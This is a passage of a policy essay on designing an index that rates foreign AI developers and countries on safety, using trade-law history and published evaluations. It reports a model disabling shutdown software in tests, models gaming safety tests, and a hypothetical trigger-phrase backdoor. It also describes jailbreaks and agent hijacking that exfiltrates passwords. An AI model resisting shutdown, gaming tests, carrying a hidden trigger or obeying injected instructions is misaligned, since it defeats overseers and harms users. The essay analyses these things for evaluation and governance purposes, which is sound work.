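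Chinese regulators have a pass mark for AI models, which their American counterparts mostly lack. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies were expected to sample at least 1,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. But most of the risks it lists concern a model's output to the public, such as political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass easily and still be good at helping someone break into a power station.

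The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a Chinese developer's internal use or a service sold only abroad. This is a serious gap for an American index of exporting countries, because the rules protect Chinese users and the index is supposed to be about American ones.

### What counts as a safety law

The list of laws behind the *Global Index for AI Safety* omits both the AI Act and the Interim Measures. For China, it has the Cybersecurity Law of 2016. It has no law for France, although the AI Act had been in force there for six months when the index came out. For South Korea, it has a cybersecurity bill, although the country's parliament had passed a general AI law six weeks before the index came out. The Canadian entry is a bill that had lapsed the month before the index's release, when the parliamentary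 session ended. The American entry, S. 754, is a 2015 Senate bill about sharing information on cyberattacks.

Some of these are probably oversights, which a careful editor could fix. Others come from the decision to count anything that relates to AI safety. Zeng's team acknowledged that most of the laws it found covered cybersecurity and information security, and that few dealt specifically with AI safety.

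Institutions are just as hard to count, because bodies with similar names can do very different work. Argentina got credit for its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which the security ministry set up to use AI against crime. Britain got credit for an institute that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

In February 2025 China launched an association as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test models itself. Several of its member organisations do run tests, though the quality is sometimes unclear. An index that scored only whether a country has a safety institute would give China and Britain the same mark.

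### Manik Roy's two errors

Manik Roy, a pollution specialist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, anticipated this problem at the 1991 hearing. He supported Boren's bill but worried about how officials would compare pollution costs between countries. According to the Senate Finance Committee's record, he warned that a comparison based on black-letter law, meaning rules as written whether or not anyone enforces them, could go wrong in two ways.

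Judging companies by their country's laws could overestimate what they spend in countries whose laws are much more ambitious than their enforcement, such as the Soviet Union, Roy's example. It could also penalise companies that do more than their country requires, which he called "unwise and a shame". Roy also thought that provinces and cities deserved credit when they enforced stricter standards than their national governments, as some did. He was talking about the import duty, but the same errors would distort an index.

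AI rules are often weakly enforced. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in only 55 per cent of cases where a country had an active framework, and in 45 per cent of those in the Global South. An index based on the texts alone would give all of those countries credit, even though the rules may not be applied in about half the cases.

Europe looks like an even clearer example. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute called the European Union a leader in AI safety regulation but ranked Mistral, Europe's top developer, last of the nine companies it graded. Mistral is French, and the Shanghai centre placed France first for responsibility.

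This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its grades also cover things that European law doesn't require, such as a strategy for preventing human extinction. So Mistral's last place doesn't prove that it broke the law or that the law will fail, but it does show that a European developer could do badly on a broad test of safety practice even with some of the world's strictest AI rules on the books. French law would have been a misleading guide to how careful Mistral was.

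The United States is an example of the opposite error. It has no general federal law on frontier AI, yet the three highest-graded companies in the same exercise were all American-owned. A score for federal law would have missed most of what those companies do, as well as the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roy feared a similar omission for strict provinces and cities. The legislation indicators in Zeng and colleagues' AGILE Index cover only national laws, so California's SB 53 would add nothing to the United States' score on them.

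American law cannot explain the differences between companies in the United States. Anthropic came first in the institute's grades and xAI seventh, although both are large American developers. A single law score for the country would be too high for xAI or too low for Anthropic.

### Adding enforcement to the score

A partial remedy is to give more points to laws that are in operation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) scores general AI laws this way. A fully enforced law gets 10 points, a partly enforced one 8, an adopted one 6 and a pending one 4. A government that has only indicated it will legislate gets 2. This is better than a simple yes or no, but a country that passes a law and doesn't enforce it still gets 6 points, and one with a bill stuck in committee gets 4.

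A stricter index could multiply the strength of the law by the share of it that officials enforce. Suppose country X's law requires 90 per cent of the home standard, but officials enforce only 30 per cent of that law and developers do nothing more. Country Y's law requires only 20 per cent, but officials enforce all of it and developers voluntarily reach 70 per cent of the standard.

| | Law as written | Law × enforcement | Actual practice |
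|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Country Y | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The adjustment corrects country X's score, but X still ranks above country Y, where developers are far more careful. Information about enforcement can't show what companies do voluntarily, so the index-maker has to examine the companies directly.

### Why law might still deserve a score

Defenders of a law-based index can reply that voluntary practice may not last. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. A company can withdraw a promise like that in an afternoon, while repealing a statute usually takes a vote. An importing country that wants to know how safe foreign models will be in three years may therefore learn more from the exporter's laws than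 from its developers' current habits. (The executive order whose repeal cost the United States first place in the AGILE Index had needed no vote, so an index built for this purpose should give executive orders less credit than statutes.)

There is some evidence that law changes what companies do. The institute noted that five American-owned developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also thought that the grades of the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai largely reflected Chinese regulation, since neither had published a framework of its own. But the American examples make it harder to credit each country for its own laws. If European rules led OpenAI to write a better framework, a law index would credit Europe, even though OpenAI is American.

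The other reply is about fairness. The French government is responsible for French law and its enforcement, but it doesn't run Mistral, and it may reasonably object to a bad mark for a private company's decisions. This is a good reason to give governments a separate score, but not to use that score as a measure of how safe a country's models are, which is what a foreign user needs to know. Boren's wording also covered governments that failed to *enforce* pollution controls, so even an index of governments alone would require information about what happens inside companies.

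A law score is probably best used as a forecast, published next to the attainment score and later checked against it. Europe offers an early test because the European Commission's power to fine AI developers is new. If law predicts practice, Mistral should have a full safety framework and noticeably better grades by about 2028. If Mistral is still near the bottom by then, the index-maker should trust the forecast less.

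## Rating developers and testing their models

The Chinese developer Z.ai considered its GLM-5.3 model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). People who want an index to rate developers directly can cite this decision. Z.ai chose how long to wait and what to fix, and its choices affected everyone whose software had a flaw the model could find. A score based on Chinese law would have been the same if Z.ai had waited two months or hadn't waited at all.

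An assessor can grade a developer's precautions from documents and surveys, or test its models to see what they will do. Several groups already do one or the other, but none scores developers against American rules.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's index, which ranked Mistral last, covers nine developers. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources such as company policies, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a survey, which four of the nine did not return. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains:

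- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders.
- Current harms (9) covers models' results on safety benchmarks, how well their safeguards hold up, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers the published documents.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
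- Governance and accountability (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reports and lobbying.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who led two of the country indices described earlier. Each expert graded only the domains in their own field, from A+ (worth 4.3) down to F (worth 0), and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

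The table adds the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered seven of the companies a year earlier.

| Developer | Country | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Britain (American-owned) | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.62 | 0.88 |
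| Alibaba Cloud | China | not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | not graded | 0.33 |

No company scored higher than Anthropic's 2.66, a C+. Large gaps between companies probably reflect real differences, but small ones may not. If one of four experts grading a domain raised a company's grade from D to C, the domain score would rise by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, which is four times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. DeepSeek's overall grade went from F in summer 2025 to D that winter and back to F in summer 2026. Its practices may have changed that much, but a small panel could produce the same swing even if they hadn't. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the experts disagreed.

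Grades also go out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence but before it published the grades in July. GLM-5.3 followed in August.

### Using the evidence without the grades

The experts graded companies against absolute standards, so their grades don't measure how close companies come to American practice. The institute also publishes the evidence the experts saw. This would be more useful than the grades to an agency working from the checklist described earlier, because the agency could use it to do its own scoring.

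Some of those facts would lower American developers' marks. One item on that checklist was whether a developer tests a new model before using it extensively inside the company. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model finished only after broad internal use. The experts also noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group, and that only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy.

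None of the nine had run a human uplift trial on the model that the institute assessed. In such a trial, researchers give two groups of people a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, and let only one group use the model. They then compare the groups' results to measure how much the model helps. American expectations for measuring uplift may soon be clearer, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, says it is taking comments on a draft guide until 22 February 2027.

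The evidence is weakest on security. The Future of Life Institute could not judge how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this. It also had to assume that official company reports were true. An agency relying on this evidence would have little information about security, one of its four areas of practice, and would depend on what companies say about themselves for much of the rest.

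### Whether the grades favour Western companies

A Chinese developer could object that many of the indicators reward Western habits of disclosure. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation. A company does better if it reports to a process run by the G7 (which China does not belong to), has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or the safety commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, or answers the institute's own survey. It also does better if it endorses a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely, although an endorsement shows what the company thinks and doesn't make any current model safer.

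The institute acknowledges that Chinese companies may make fewer public promises partly because their government expects other things of them, such as following draft rules and technical standards that are not yet binding. It therefore gave the experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain, from national laws down to policy guidance. For the 2026 edition it also summarized the relevant parts of the European code and of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The experts could give this background as much weight as they liked.

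The grades are partial evidence against the objection. If the information-sharing domain were the problem, Chinese companies should do especially badly in it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D for information sharing and DeepSeek got a D-, in each case better than the company's overall grade. Leaving that domain out would lower their scores.

Risk assessment lowered their grades more. All three got an F, and the institute found little of substance to assess. They may hardly test for dangerous abilities, or they may test and not publish the results. The institute says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

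The current harms domain depends less on what companies choose to publish, because outsiders can run the benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- in this domain, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind (C) and well above Meta (D-) and xAI (F). These grades give the objection some support, although serious incidents also lowered several American companies' grades. The objection has much less support in DeepSeek's case, because DeepSeek got a D-, and it and Mistral did far worse than the other companies on the benchmarks.

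### Ratings of published documents

SaferAI, a non-profit research group, rates companies' safety frameworks. It looks at how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, what it will do when a model reaches one, and who is in charge. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its frameworks domain but had its own experts assign the grades.

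Reading a framework carefully this way can reveal real weaknesses. The experts found few numerical thresholds, for example, and a company that never says what result would count as dangerous can always decide that it hasn't reached it. But a framework rating covers only promises, so Z.ai's two-week delay would not have improved its rating. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a framework at all.

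Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, scores what developers disclose about their models. Disclosure helps outsiders judge a company, but a developer that openly described weak testing could still score well, and one with excellent but secret security would lose points. In an index of safety practice, a transparency score would fit under reporting and audit but would be a poor substitute for evidence in the other three areas.

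### Government tests of Chinese models

The US government tests foreign models through a centre at NIST. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government has since renamed it again, but most of its published tests carry the name CAISI.

Two of the methods it uses, jailbreaking and agent hijacking, test safeguards directly. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that a model reads while working for a user. The model then follows those instructions, perhaps by sending the user's passwords to the attacker.

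CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models.

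The later evaluations varied in what they covered:

| Published | Model | Safeguards or security tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | None | Modest improvement in ability; heavily censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | About eight months behind American models in ability |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, cyber and biology requests | Mixed |
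| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Whether it refused to carry out cyberattacks | Safeguards did not stop it |

Two of these four evaluations did not test safeguards, so an index-maker could not get a safety score for each model from CAISI's reports alone.

The GLM-5.2 evaluation has the most detail on safety. CAISI gave the model 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. CAISI also tried 31 public hijacking attacks, and none succeeded.

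CAISI gave the same model ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the biology test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would look more dangerous than it was.

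Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. The model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also notes that the testers switched off the American developers' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure what the models could do.

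### Ability scores, and a possible use for them

Most of CAISI's work measures what models can do, which affects how much weak safeguards matter. A model that will attempt any cyberattack but always fails does less harm than one that succeeds half the time.

To combine many benchmarks into one figure, CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

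$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converts the results to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and gave 1,260 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by $3^{2.3}$, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

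An index could use the same method for safety, with attacks in place of exam questions and resistance in place of ability. This would help with the problem described earlier, that adding an item to the checklist lowers everyone's score. Because the method estimates the difficulty of each attack, testers could replace old attacks with new ones and still compare results between years, as long as they used some of the same attacks in both years.

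But the formula assumes that each model has a single level of resistance. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the attack-building tasks, so a single figure would describe it badly. The index would need at least a separate scale for each kind of misuse, and possibly for each way of asking.

### Choosing American models for the comparison

Any comparison with the United States depends on which American models represent it. In CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test, DeepSeek's model resisted 6 per cent of malicious requests and the American models resisted 92 per cent. Dividing DeepSeek's rate by the American rate gives a safeguards score of about 0.07. Against a weaker American model that resisted 30 per cent, DeepSeek's score would be 0.2, about three times as high, even though its model had not changed.

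The figure for hijacking is even harder to use, because a ratio doesn't show how common the problem is. A rate twelve times as high as another could be 6 per cent if the lower rate is 0.5 per cent, or 60 per cent if it is 5 per cent. Calculating a score between 0 and 1 would require the rates themselves.

CAISI sometimes explains how it chose a reference model. To compare DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost, it excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more. This left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also committed to its ability benchmarks before it saw the results. This mattered because, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI estimated the gap at eight months.

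The safeguard comparison in the GLM-5.2 evaluation is more open to dispute. The American models were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and CAISI tested them with the companies' extra protections on, including programs that screen requests. It ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, with no such protections added. CAISI's reason is that anyone who downloads and runs the model gets it in this form. Z.ai can fairly reply that its own app may have protections that CAISI never tested, and CAISI warns that tests through the developers' services might give different results.

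Both arguments are reasonable, because they concern different users. An index could give two figures for an open-weight model, one for the downloaded version and one for the developer's own service. Its compilers should also test American open-weight models the same way. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the gap comes from careless Chinese developers or from releasing the weights.

Foreign developers might also question the tester's motives. When the first DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's official tasks, which include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the centre credited GLM-5.2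 with resisting hijackers, which an agency that only wanted to embarrass Chinese companies could have left out. But doubts about its motives make it important that others can repeat the tests.

### Tests that anyone can repeat

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a test on an open-weight model. They can use the settings its developer recommends and check their setup by reproducing some of the developer's published scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The developer can't refuse access, notice the test and respond differently, or quietly change the model halfway through.

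At least four groups had tested GLM-5.3 by the end of October 2026. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. On 29 September Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on.

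Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks and sometimes broke its instructions. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute measured the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's.

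Anthropic sells a competing product, so its figures for GLM-5.3 would normally deserve some suspicion, but anyone can download the model and try the same kinds of attack. The claim about Anthropic's own models is harder to check, because outsiders can reach those models only through services that Anthropic controls.

Chinese groups also test Chinese models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. In one, the model received a warning that software was about to shut it down, and it disabled that software 39 per cent of the time. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. Fangcun also found that the model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several safety tests.

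According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek and tested the model through the same public connection as paying customers. Its results therefore cover DeepSeek's own service, which CAISI's method does not test. An index that used both kinds of test would have better evidence on Chinese developers. Beijing would also find it harder to dismiss criticism from a Chinese group than from the US Commerce Department.

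Test results of every kind have become harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported this of Chinese models in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

### What a model's behaviour leaves out

Model tests mainly provide evidence about safeguards, one of the four areas of practice. They can't show whether the developer guards its weights, what its staff do with a model before release, or whether it tells anyone about a serious failure. They also can't show whether the developer ran its own tests and ignored the results. If a company found a dangerous flaw and released the model anyway, an outside tester would see the flaw but not that the company had known about it.

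A model can also behave well for reasons other than its developer's care. It might fail to help a would-be attacker because it isn't capable enough, which could change with the next version. It might also have learned its good behaviour from another developer's model. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on abilities extracted from American ones. If a developer trains its model on an American model's answers, it may learn the American model's refusals as well as its abilities, and the test would partly measure the American company's work.

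The committee also warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A model could, for instance, write secure code except when a request contained a particular phrase. Testers who didn't know the phrase would be unlikely to find the problem, even if they had the model's weights. To rule this out, an assessor would need information about the developer, namely how it trained the model and who had been able to interfere with the model.

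Tests are still a useful check on what a company says about itself. Z.ai said it would use its two-week delay to strengthen GLM-5.3's controls, and a grader working from documents might have given it full marks for that. Anthropic's results suggest that the controls were still easy to bypass. On the checklist, Z.ai should get some credit under testing for pausing to check the model before releasing the weights, and a low score under safeguards for the model it released.

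## An international standard, an independent assessor, or no index yet

Z.ai could accept every fact behind a low safeguards score and still object that nobody in Beijing had agreed to the checklist. Senators heard similar objections in 1991, mostly from people who shared Boren's aims. Barry Kellman, a law professor at DePaul University, wanted an international standard. Manik Roy wanted an international body to do the measuring. Scott Bush, a visiting fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, thought it was too early for an index.

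### Kellman's case against American standards

Kellman agreed that lax rules abroad were costing American jobs. He told the hearing that at least 40 furniture makers in Southern California had moved to the Tijuana area or planned to open plants there. If they stayed in California, they had to install spray chambers that cost $250,000 each. He wanted GATT to allow duties on goods from a polluting factory, but only if the importing country could show that the factory had broken an international standard.

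Kellman gave three reasons for not using American standards, according to the Senate Finance Committee's record. First, people abroad had no part in choosing them, so imposing them would intrude on other countries' right to govern themselves. Second, they were too indeterminate to apply abroad. Even inside the United States, a factory's emission limit depended on its location and on which of several legal tests applied, and Kellman called working this out "a daunting task". Third, other governments would see the standards as protectionism and might retaliate.

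The argument about self-government is stronger against a duty than against an index, because a published score leaves China free to regulate as it likes, just as a travel warning leaves a country free to run its own police. It is also weaker when the harm occurs in another country. If someone uses a Chinese model to attack a hospital in Ohio, the patients had no say in China's rules either.

The indeterminacy is also a problem for an index. The state laws set different reporting deadlines, and only Illinois will require audits. Whoever writes the checklist has to choose which requirements to use, and each choice changes the score of every foreign developer.

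Bush gave an example of how the idea could be turned against American companies. European officials were proposing a carbon tax of about $10 a barrel on oil. If Europe also charged it on imports from countries without such a tax, American exporters would have to pay. In the AI version, the EU could publish its own index scoring American developers against its AI Act, and the US government would have little ground to complain.

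Kellman made an exception for standards that another country had accepted in negotiations. The same exception would help an AI index, because some foreign developers have made international promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. By summer 2026 neither Mistral nor Z.ai had published one. An index-maker could mark them down for breaking that promise without relying on American law.

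### What trade law allows

Kellman also had a legal reason to prefer an international standard. GATT let a country apply its product rules to imports, but the American tuna embargo concerned how boats caught the fish, which made no difference to the tuna as a product. The 1991 panel also decided that GATT's exceptions for protecting animals and natural resources applied only within a country's own jurisdiction, and that the United States had not tried hard enough to negotiate. Kellman disliked the result but thought the panel had little choice. He told Baucus that an embargo could have been legal if an international norm had forbidden the fishing method.

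A dispute about lobsters had the opposite outcome. The United States banned live Canadian lobsters below the American minimum size, although lobsters in Canadian waters mature at a smaller size. A panel applying GATT law accepted the ban because American lobsters had to meet the same limit, according to *Effects of Environmental Regulations on Trade and Competitiveness*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1992 paper.

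A rule that any model offered to Americans must resist known jailbreaks would resemble the lobster rule, because a tester can check the model itself. A rule that every developer must hire an outside auditor would resemble the tuna embargo, because a company with an auditor and a company without one could produce identical models. Of the four areas in the checklist, only safeguards are mainly about the product.

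Later rulings gave governments more room. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp imports from countries that did not require their boats to protect sea turtles, usually by fitting nets with an escape hatch. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had replaced GATT's institutions in 1995. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could in principle restrict imports to protect turtles, even though the rule concerned fishing methods. But it ruled against the United States for demanding that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever the conditions in their waters, and for negotiating seriously with some countries but not others.

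The United States then changed its guidelines to accept foreign programmes that were comparably effective. Malaysia challenged the revised guidelines and lost in 2001. American officials had not concluded a treaty with Malaysia by then, but their serious effort to negotiate one was enough.

The shrimp rulings partly answer Kellman, because they let a country use its own standard if it gives credit for other ways of reaching the same result. Some items on an American AI checklist would need rewriting to pass this test. For instance, a point for having a board safety committee would become a point for having someone who can stop a release and does not report to the sales department. A Chinese company might earn that point through a regulator's review before launch, if the review covered the same dangers.

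### Whether weak rules are a subsidy

The WTO's subsidy agreement mostly concerns financial contributions, such as grants, cheap loans and uncollected taxes, that benefit particular companies or industries. A government that never requires pollution control gives companies no money and forgoes none it was owed. The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter concluded that a duty like Boren's would probably violate GATT and that GATT's members were unlikely to change the rules to allow it. If lax pollution rules justified a duty, lax rules on labour or workplace safety might justify one too.

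*Effects of Environmental Regulations on Trade and Competitiveness* also raises a problem with comparing standards. A country can set looser limits on factory smoke than the United States and still have cleaner air, because it has fewer factories or better winds, so its looser limits may suit its conditions. This defence is weaker for AI, since a downloaded model behaves the same way in every country. But a developer whose models are too weak to do much harm might still reasonably spend less on testing.

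In March 2024 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on import duties that went part of the way towards Boren's idea. It allowed the department to treat an uncollected fine or fee owed to a foreign government as a financial contribution, one of the elements of a subsidy. It also allowed the department to consider weak environmental, labour, human rights and property protections when deciding whether a country's production costs were distorted. That decision affects anti-dumping duties, which are charges on goods sold below a fair price. The rule took effect on 24 April 2024.

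The part about fines oddly misses countries that have no pollution law. If a steel mill owes a $5 million pollution fine and the ministry never collects it, Commerce can count the $5 million towards a subsidy. But if the country next door has no pollution law, its mills owe no fines, so Commerce has nothing to count. Boren's bill would have covered both countries, because it counted missing laws too.

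### Services and free downloads

These rules were written for goods. A company in Ohio that pays by use for a model running in Hangzhou is buying a service, and WTO members have never agreed on countervailing duties for services. Free downloads are even harder to reach, because a 20 per cent duty on them would raise nothing.

The WTO's separate agreement on services entitles foreign companies to equal treatment with domestic ones only in the sectors each country has listed. Most of these lists date from the 1990s, and governments can disagree about whether they cover chatbots. The United States lost such a dispute in 2005, when the WTO's Appellate Body decided that the US list included online betting, which American officials said they had never meant to open to foreigners. The agreement has exceptions for protecting human life and for national security, so a government that restricted a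 dangerous model would have a defence.

In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) warns that governments can shape AI regulation to favour their own companies, and that such rules could breach the trade principle of non-discrimination. She also describes how the European Union already judges foreign countries by its own standard, letting personal data flow freely only to those whose privacy protection it considers adequate. The European Commission proposes each decision, a board of data protection regulators gives an opinion, and representatives of the member countries approve it. By 2024, only 15 countries had qualified.

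The United States has twice failed to meet the EU's standard for data protection. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's highest court struck down arrangements that had let companies send Europeans' data to America, and both times American officials had to negotiate a replacement. This is some evidence that a rating based on one side's standard can lead to an agreement, at least when losing the rating is expensive.

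Governments can also control AI services directly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an export licence requirement on an American developer's models. The developer could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the affected models for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter guardrails.

An importing country has similar powers over a foreign service. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans, citing national security, but people who already had the program could keep using it. Similarly, trade measures could restrict Z.ai's paid service, but Americans could keep using copies of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 that they had already downloaded. The developer that controlled its model most carefully would therefore be the easiest to punish.

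### Certifying countries against a common standard

Kellman wanted Washington to help develop international norms first and then use trade measures to enforce them. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed something close to this for AI. Their plan has five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI, at first for risks they all share, such as threats to public safety. They can go on disagreeing about privacy and other matters.
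2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator supervises the companies there.
3. A new International AI Organization checks whether the country meets the standards and certifies the country. It does not certify companies.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell them specialised chips.
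5. After a period of notice, a country may have to include these bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

The last, optional step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each country usually hopes others will bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under this rule, a country that kept buying from the offender would risk losing its own access to the certified market.

The second step uses national regulators to protect trade secrets. China would be unlikely to let a team with American members inspect DeepSeek's offices, and the United States would likely object to a team with Chinese members at OpenAI. Countries that cannot afford their own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

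*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the research centre GovAI, where Trager worked, says national rules alone won't be enough because both the harms and the supply chains cross borders. But the supply chains also make the import ban hard to enforce. Suppose a Brazilian company builds hospital software on an open-weight model from an uncertified country, and a German company puts that software in a scanner. An American customs officer inspecting the scanner would have no easy way to tell that it relies on that model.

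Users would also learn little about individual developers from a certificate, for the same reason that French law was a poor guide to Mistral. Trager and colleagues modelled their plan partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and gives each country separate marks for its laws and for how well they work. Doing the same for AI would deal with Roy's worry about black-letter law, but the second set of marks covers a country's whole system, not individual banks.

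The plan depends on governments agreeing on minimum standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that they agree on which subjects to regulate but differ on nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea define it by a property of the model and add a numerical threshold. The others use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, so two countries that both promise to regulate "frontier AI" could mean different models.

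The United States, the largest developer country, has also rejected the general approach. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trager and colleagues had suggested that a global summit set milestones for the new organisation, with agreement on its structure six months later. Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, but none created the organisation.

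The 2023 plan allows a few countries to set up the system first and others to join later. Some of the groundwork doesn't require a treaty. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* looks at whether each country's accreditation body belongs to an international mutual recognition arrangement, and whether the country has signed an agreement on AI regulation with another country. If American and Chinese auditors recognised each other's certificates for even one test, an index could use the results without either country inspecting the other's companies.

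### How aviation does it

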